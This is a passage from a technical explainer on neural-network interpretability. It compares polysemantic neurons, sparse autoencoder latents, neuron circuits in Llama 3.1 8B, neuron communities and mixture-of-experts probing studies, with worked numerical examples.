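| A and B | Half each for the tokens of A and B | Half each for the tokens of C and D | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The neuron with a single meaning gives a perfect prediction a quarter of the time but leaves three possibilities the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3. The polysemantic neuron always leaves two possibilities, for a loss of ln 2, so it is better under cross-entropy, which language models use. The two neurons have the same squared error. SAEs train on squared error, which is one reason they may avoid the problem.

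#### Rare features strengthen the argument

In this example, knowing whether the neuron is on reduces the loss by the entropy of its on-off state:

$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

Here q is the share of tokens on which the neuron is active. H is largest at q = ½, so the example alone gives a reason for neurons to be active half the time and can't explain why they become sparse. But if something else limits a neuron's activity, the same formula shows how to make H as large as possible within that limit.

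Suppose there are 1,000 features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, and a neuron can be active on at most 3% of tokens. A neuron dedicated to one feature lowers the loss by 0.008, while one that responds to 30 features lowers it by 0.135, about 17 times as much. The polysemantic neuron is better because it narrows down the next token much more often, even though its activation doesn't show which of the 30 features is present.

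The preference depends on how common the features are. If A is present 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a neuron that responds to any two features. Very common features can therefore have their own neurons. Real layers have thousands of neurons with graded outputs, and other neurons could distinguish features that activate the same neuron. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their experiments that training with cross-entropy generally favors representing more features polysemantically.

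### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

If sparse neurons don't reveal the features, researchers can train an SAE and inspect its latents, but interpretable latents aren't sufficient evidence that the model learned those features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights.

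The SAEs took as input the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, rather than MLP neuron activations. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the vector had entries and usually allowed 32 latents to be active on a token. For 100 latents from each SAE, another language model wrote a description of what activated the latent. That model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the latent.

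In many cases, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. This was clearest in the larger models, while the smallest random models scored relatively low. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, even a repeated one. Scores then fell close to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete loss of structure, but not the difference between a trained transformer and a random one.

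#### Where the structure comes from

Text is already sparse before a model processes it, since each position contains just one of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Random layers can preserve this. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features with few non-zero entries and the columns of D are their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are present, but their directions change. Heap and colleagues also found that passing word vectors through a random two-layer MLP made them easier for an SAE to reconstruct sparsely, so random networks may also add apparent sparsity. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

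The trained models did differ from the random ones in what their latents represented. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In random models, latents in every layer tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in trained models the range of tokens increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. The measure is only a rough guide to abstractness, because a latent that responds to many unrelated tokens would also score highly.

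An SAE can find sparse, describable latents even in a model that hasn't had the training that makes ReLU neurons sparse, so finding them in a trained model with few active neurons doesn't show that one kind of sparsity caused the other.

#### Replies and further tests

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several other researchers accepted the result but thought it was partly due to the procedure for writing and scoring descriptions.

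*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs from trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did much better on most tests. These included sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept, and spurious correlation removal, which checks whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. The random model's SAEs did better on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept.

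*SAEBench* warns that these tests were meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, and that concepts are usually harder to identify in a random model to begin with. Chanin's later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that nobody should use spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation at their standard settings to evaluate SAEs. Those two tests produced one result in favour of the trained model and the main result against it, so both results count for less. Sparse probing is still evidence that SAEs find more in trained models, though the warning about comparing different models applies to it too.

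Good reconstruction is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.

Interventions provide stronger evidence, because they test whether a model uses a direction. When Bricken, Templeton and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script latent from the MLP's activations, their model gave lower probabilities to Arabic text that followed. They also found a latent in a second transformer, trained from a different random start, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic-script latent. On its own, the correlation could reflect structure in the text that both models share, but the subtraction shows that the direction affects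 the model's predictions. Heap and colleagues don't dispute such findings and claim only that high average scores for descriptions don't establish them.

### Which inferences are valid

A neuron that is rarely active can't reliably detect a common feature. If a feature always activates a neuron, the feature can't be present more often than the neuron is active. For example, a neuron active on 2.7% of tokens can't reliably detect a feature present on 10% of them. This limit applies to each feature separately, so we can't use it to tell whether the neuron responds to one feature or many.

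In the four-neuron example, each feature is present on 0.07% of tokens, while each neuron is active on 2.6%, which suggests that every neuron serves many features. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that an SAE's neurons reliably learned single features when they were active about as often as the feature occurred. They did not test whether the same holds for a transformer's own neurons. If it does, low activity would help a neuron learn a single feature only when it matches that feature's frequency, and a neuron active on 3% of tokens would be far too active for a feature as rare as Arabic script.

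Researchers need to examine a neuron's weak activations as well as its strong ones to show that it represents a single feature. Showing that a layer represents more features than it has neurons requires directions that describe its activations better than the neurons do, and evidence that the model uses those directions. In T5-Base, an average of 83 neurons are active in each MLP activation vector, and their values describe it exactly, so a dictionary that needed 83 latents to approximate the vector would not make the description sparser.

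A high active fraction is not evidence against sparse features, as the 500-neuron example shows. Models with SiLU or GELU can therefore have sparse features even though almost none of their activations are exactly zero. A high active fraction also doesn't rule out individual neurons as useful units of analysis, which is why researchers have traced neuron circuits in Llama.

None of these experiments followed a single ReLU model through training to see whether its neurons became less polysemantic as the model's active fraction fell. Such a test would need to compare neurons over their whole range of activity. A neuron that loses only its weak responses becomes sparser and may look easier to interpret, even if its strong responses remain mixed.

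## Circuits of individual neurons compared with learned dictionaries

Neurons can help explain a model's behaviour even if each has several meanings, as long as only a few affect any one output. Circuit tracing tests this by looking for a small set of internal units that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing between "has" and "have". The units can be neurons or SAE latents, so researchers can use the same test to compare the two.

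### How circuit tracing works

The unfinished sentence "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit of "have" minus the logit of "has", written m, measures how much higher the model scores the correct verb.

The procedure scores every unit by its effect on m and keeps the highest-scoring units as the circuit. It then ablates all the others, which here means fixing each one at its average activation over a set of examples. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, m should barely change. The reverse test ablates only the circuit, which should remove the preference. Two ratios express the results:

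$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

The subscripts show which units still work normally. Suppose m is 5.0 in the full model, 1.0 with every unit ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit working, and 1.2 with everything except the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4.0, or 0.90, and completeness is 0.2/4.0, or 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

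### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with four subject-verb agreement tasks. Some inputs are as short as "The parents", while others put a phrase between the subject and the verb. For each task, they selected circuits using 300 pairs of inputs that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

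Earlier studies had compared SAE latents with the entries of the MLP's output vector, not with its neuron activations. Arora and colleagues tested both and found that circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

One reason is that a single neuron affects many output entries. A neuron with output weights (1, −1, 2, 1) changes all four entries of a four-number output, so a circuit needs four output entries to capture what one neuron does. Arora and colleagues also suggest that applying an activation function to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with neurons, and output entries have no such function. The earlier comparisons therefore made neurons look much worse than they are.

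#### Finding the right neurons

The size of a circuit also depends on how well the scores identify the units that matter. Arora and colleagues first computed the scores with Integrated Gradients. This standard method changes a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient of m over these steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. With these scores, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

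They then switched to RelP, which multiplies the same change in activation by a single gradient. To compute that gradient, RelP treats parts of the model as linear. It freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. It also halves the gradient wherever a gated MLP multiplies two projections of its input.

The halving prevents double counting. With SiLU's factor frozen, a gated neuron's output is a product of two terms that both grow with the input. If the input is a single number x, the output might be 3x · 2x = 6x². At x = 1, the output is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by the input attributes twice the actual output to the input.

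With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed. RelP's approximations affect only which neurons are chosen, since the final test runs the original model. Integrated Gradients had therefore missed small circuits that existed in the model.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons across 32 layers of 14,336 each. Arora and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate unit, so 200 units are less than 0.05% of those available even at a single position.

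Choosing the neurons with single sentences instead of pairs gave similar results. In Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output entries and close in size to SAE circuits. For the 2-billion-parameter model, SAEs with about 65,000 latents did not give noticeably smaller circuits than SAEs with about 16,000.

#### Small circuits can still be hard to understand

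The connections between the neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections on one example. They needed about 100,000 of these connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

A neuron in a small circuit can also have more than one meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuit had a large positive output on the English word "it" and a large negative output on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The test shows that the neuron matters for English verbs, but it doesn't rule out functions other than agreement.

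For a harder task, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

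These interventions show that some individual neurons have specific, understandable effects. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and most of the 257 still have no clear role. Arora and colleagues concede that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Circuit tracing usually starts with a task that researchers have chosen, which may favour behaviours that are easy to describe. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together on ordinary text.

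They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the last token by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than they would by chance, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities of at most 128 neurons.

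#### Three causal tests

Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. If the model had been certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means that it fell to about 50%.

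A community explains some of the model's layers on a prompt if it passes three tests:

- Removing the community from those layers gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7, so the community is necessary.
- Removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers gives a KL divergence of at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient.
- Removing the community and the other neurons together gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7, so the layers themselves matter.

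The last test is needed because any community would look sufficient in layers that have little effect on the prediction. All three tests leave attention and the MLPs in other layers working. The tests for sufficiency and for the layers' importance also keep a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", Shilov and colleagues obtained these results:

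| Neurons working in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Only four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| The six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The ten neurons in the last row almost reproduce the prediction made with all 86,016 neurons in those layers. Removing only the six typically made predictions worse than removing the six along with nearly all the others. This means that without the six, the remaining neurons harmed the predictions.

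The community also contains redundancy. On prompts where it passed the tests, removing any single neuron hardly changed the result, even though one neuron could perform most of the community's function alone. A test that removes neurons one at a time could therefore miss the whole group. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

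#### How much of the model's behaviour the groups explain

The communities passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. That share was 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers together, and 3.3% when it had to explain at least twelve. Communities of up to 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Some of this coverage would occur by chance. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities explained at least one layer on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones, so about seven percentage points depend on which neurons are grouped together.

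Most of the communities have narrow roles. When a language model classified those from one clustering run, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other" and nearly 20% lowered the probability of a particular word. Only 3.7% handled retrieval or computation, such as copying, factual recall and arithmetic. Grammar communities made up 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the communities explained, because the same rules apply to so much text.

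#### What the unexplained prompts may mean

The other 90% of prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, but the method could also have missed small groups for several reasons:

- A behaviour may be too rare in the ten million prompts for its neurons to form a community.
- Each clustering run assigns a neuron to only one community, even if the model uses it for several purposes.
- The method looks only at the last token, so it misses neurons that do their work earlier in the prompt.
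- If many neurons can replace one another, removing a small group may not change the prediction enough to pass the necessity test.

Small groups may therefore explain more behaviour than coverage indicates. Coverage can also overstate how many predictions researchers fully understand, because a prompt counts even if a community explains only one layer's contribution. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models reserve small groups for common operations that need precise answers, such as closing a bracket. They acknowledge that common operations are also easier for their method to find.

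### Few important neurons, but many active ones

In Llama's gated MLPs, almost every neuron is non-zero on every token. Small circuits in this model are therefore evidence of a different kind of sparsity, in which few neurons matter for a particular output. The scoring method shows how the two can come apart. Here are four hypothetical neurons on a pair of sentences, with scores calculated as in RelP:

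| Neuron | Activation, plural subject | Activation, singular subject | Effect on m per unit of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All four neurons are active on both sentences, but nearly all the effect comes from neuron B. Neuron A has the largest activation, but it influences m equally in both sentences, so it can't help distinguish singular from plural.

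For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of neurons that count as "in use" depends on the question:

| Question | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many are non-zero on a token? | Nearly all 458,752 | Almost 100% |
| How many are left at critical sparsity, with 99% of accuracy on nine tasks? | About 221,000 | 48% |
| How many units are in a circuit for subject-verb agreement? | About 200 | Less than 0.05% |

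The critical sparsity figure comes from Szatkowski and colleagues. It is much higher than the last one partly because it covers many tasks, which can depend on different neurons. They also set removed activations to zero, while Arora and colleagues fix them at their averages. The neurons outside an agreement circuit therefore still supply a constant contribution, and 200 neurons could not run the model by themselves.

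Shilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance. They repeated their search with different ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer:

| How they chose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation multiplied by gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone, in three versions | 2.53–2.74% |
| Shuffled communities, for comparison | 2.91% |

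Choosing the most active neurons gave slightly lower coverage than shuffling the communities. Activation size still helps when combined with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each neuron.

In a ReLU model, setting a neuron's output to zero has an effect only if the neuron is active, so the active fraction limits how many neurons can matter in this test. In T5-Base, an average of 83 neurons per layer are active on a token, and setting the others to zero would change nothing. But fixing an inactive neuron at its average output would make it partly active, which could change the model's output. For example, a neuron that is active only with plural subjects also carries information when it stays at zero.

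Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have allowed models to represent more features without making circuits larger, but they did not compare architectures. Neither they nor Shilov and colleagues tested a ReLU model, so their experiments don't show whether emergent sparsity makes circuits smaller.

### Whether sparser models have clearer neurons

Mixture-of-experts models allow a partial test because their designers can choose what share of the experts processes each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared neurons in mixture-of-experts and ordinary models, using 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming code and LaTeX.

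For each concept, a simple classifier, called a probe, was trained to recognise it from the activations of between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron closely tracks the concept, and the more neurons the probe needs, the more spread out the concept is.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better, especially in single-neuron probes, and the advantage grew as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25% of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion, which suggests that total size isn't the reason for the advantage.

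However, the test favours mixture-of-experts models in several ways. Herbst and colleagues used the best expert for each concept and tested it only on the tokens the router sent to it. A neuron could miss most examples of a concept and still get a perfect score if the router sent those examples to other experts.

Small samples could also inflate the scores. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept. With 6% of experts active for each token, an average expert would receive about 310 of these tokens, with about 80 of them used in the final test. Qwen3-30B-A3B has thousands of experts across its layers, so the best of them may score well partly by luck. Sparser routing generally means more experts and fewer tokens for each, which would increase this effect and could explain some of the reported trend.

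A good probe also doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning, since the neuron might respond to concepts the test didn't include. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are free of superposition, but they do argue that ordinary neurons are hard to interpret because they "fire on almost all tokens". Neurons in SwiGLU models do have non-zero outputs on almost all tokens, but the small circuits in Llama show that few of those outputs need to matter for a particular prediction.

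Routing may also move some of the mixing of unrelated meanings from neurons to experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that models have an incentive to send unrelated kinds of text to the same expert. Kinds of text that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, for the same reason that rare features can share neurons. The choice of expert could then have several meanings even if each neuron inside the expert had only one.

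#### One word with several meanings

Tests can also overstate how many unrelated things a neuron represents. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may look polysemantic when it is just detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured the size of this effect using 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

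One study compared MLP activations on pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. Sentences that used the same word in different senses had more similar activations than sentences that used different words for the same meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. The effect of word form weakened in later layers of GPT-2, where the model has had more chance to use context.

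Ait Hou and Hwa found that, among neurons a standard measure marked as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. They used only ambiguous words for this figure, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all polysemanticity is an error. When they corrected the measure for neurons that detect word forms, about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons originally marked as polysemantic lost the label, so word form explains only some of the apparent polysemanticity.

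SAEs have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words responded similarly to both senses, and an SAE with four times as many latents did no better. One GPT-2 latent responded similarly to both senses of 232 ambiguous words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa describe it as encoding word form, but it responds to so many words that its activation alone can't be used to identify which one is present.

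According to Shilov and colleagues, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) proposes the related idea that much apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons generalise repeatedly across related patterns. They also cite *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), in which Tigges and colleagues use short descriptions to predict strong neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A neuron's weaker activations could still have other meanings. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company that also employs most of the researchers behind the community study, so their support for that study is not fully independent.

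### What dictionaries still offer

Learned dictionaries remain useful for features that no single neuron represents clearly, such as Arabic script in the model of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. A neuron circuit could include all the neurons involved, but a researcher would then have to work out what they represent together. Grouping neurons into communities helps, but unlike a dictionary direction, a community doesn't specify how much each neuron contributes.

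Earlier attempts to describe neurons one at a time had little success. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons (1.7%). Better explanations might raise this share, but researchers had good reason to look for units other than neurons.

The choice between neurons and SAE latents also depends on the scoring method. With Integrated Gradients, a common method, SAE latents gave smaller circuits than neurons. The tie with RelP comes from subject-verb agreement, a simple grammatical choice that may suit neurons particularly well. Shilov and colleagues covered far more behaviours but did not run their causal tests on SAE latents, so their results don't show whether a dictionary could explain more than 10.3% of the prompts.

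Unlike a learned dictionary, neurons require no additional training, and their activations describe the layer exactly. An SAE leaves some of the activation vector unexplained, and Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include this error as a unit. An SAE circuit can therefore be small and faithful partly because it includes a unit that nobody has interpreted.

Parts of a transformer outside the MLPs may have no neurons to use. The residual stream, for example, has no activation function that singles out individual entries. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with him. He considers MLPs "fairly sparse and tractable already" but expects the residual stream to need a method that finds meaningful subspaces of several directions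 each.
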